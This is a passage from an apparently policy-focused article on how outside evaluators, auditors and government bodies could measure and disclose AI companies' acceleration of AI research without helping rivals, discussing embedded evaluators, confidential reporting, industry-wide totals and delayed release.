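An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within a company, with continuing access to its staff and systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to take in such evaluators, who could see information that no current law requires the companies to disclose. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that these evaluators are separate from METR's study, but that the study illustrates why they are a good idea, because reviewers with more access form a clearer picture.

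Continuing access would be particularly useful for detecting compounding. METR's study produced one estimate of Anthropic's pace, but evaluators who stayed could repeat the same measurements for each new model. They could also observe trials as they happened, instead of relying on what staff remembered, and check how the company classified its spending before it reported the totals.

The usefulness of outside evaluators depends on terms that a company can set. Evaluators hired to look for dangerous behaviour might never see the research budget. A company could also withdraw access after an unwelcome finding, or prevent the evaluators from publishing it. IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation place its own staff inside AI companies. Those staff would answer to the government and could ask several companies the same questions.

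The White House accord of September 2026 is another possible route. The Associated Press reported that its signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check all six figures in the sketch, but the accord is voluntary, and the AP's description does not include research automation in the audit.

### Publishing without helping rivals

Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence on the grounds that revealing the causes of a speed-up could help others go faster. IFP considers such concerns manageable, arguing that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical metrics, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. IFP would still protect details of recent breakthroughs, especially those that foreign companies lack.

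Some of the six figures are riskier to publish than others. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of efficiency growth as low to moderate, the capital share as moderate and the breakdown of compute as high. The breakdown includes the share spent on AI agents, and a rival that learned a company had doubled its pace after moving 30 per cent of its research budget into agents would know to spend more on agents too. But that share is also one of the most useful figures for estimating loop strength.

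AI companies could report the sensitive figures confidentially to a government body. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers, with details for the government and a more general account for the public. The government could then compare companies and, with the right legal powers, require them to answer its questions. In January 2024, the US government used the Defense Production Act to collect information confidentially from AI developers. That September it proposed a rule to make such reporting regular, but it never finalised the rule.

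Confidential reporting would also require the public to trust officials who may lack the expertise to interpret the figures. IFP wants the federal AI centre to have at least 184 staff, and thinks overseeing automated research would need substantially more. Some workshop participants who had worked in government said that AI companies already share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty could make companies more guarded, by giving lawyers more say over disclosure, and could fix in law a list of indicators that soon goes out of date. Officials could start with informal requests and reserve legal powers for the few figures that companies refuse to provide.

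Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report some metrics as industry-wide totals, which would protect individual companies' secrets. But totals can also obscure a sharp speed-up at one company, which is what governments most need to notice. If five companies started at the same pace and one doubled its pace while the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 20 per cent. A regulator could publish the highest figure alongside the average without naming the company, though rivals might guess which one it was.

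Outside audits with published conclusions would tell the public more. METR's study shows that this can work even when a company keeps most of the evidence secret, but readers have to take much of the study on trust. A company and its auditor could reduce this problem by agreeing, before the work begins, on a few results that the auditor will publish regardless of what they show. These could include the change in pace, AI's estimated share of it and the range of uncertainty for both. The company could still protect its methods, but it couldn't remove any of those numbers after seeing them.

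Releasing the figures after a delay would eventually let anyone check the auditor's work, but choosing the delay is difficult. If the pace of AI research doubled every year, a six-month delay would leave the public about seven months of progress behind, measured at the original pace, and a one-year delay would leave it about 17 months behind. But faster progress also makes old secrets less valuable, because rivals find the same methods or move on to better ones. A rule could therefore release the figures once the company had improved on the model they describe by a set number of points, so that the delay would shorten as progress sped up.

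Governments could combine these approaches. A public body could receive all six figures each quarter, an auditor could publish the agreed conclusions soon afterwards, and the company could release the details once they would no longer help its rivals much. Foreign companies might still refuse to take part. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider using intelligence agencies to learn about automation at companies outside their jurisdiction, but the public would find the resulting estimates much harder to check.
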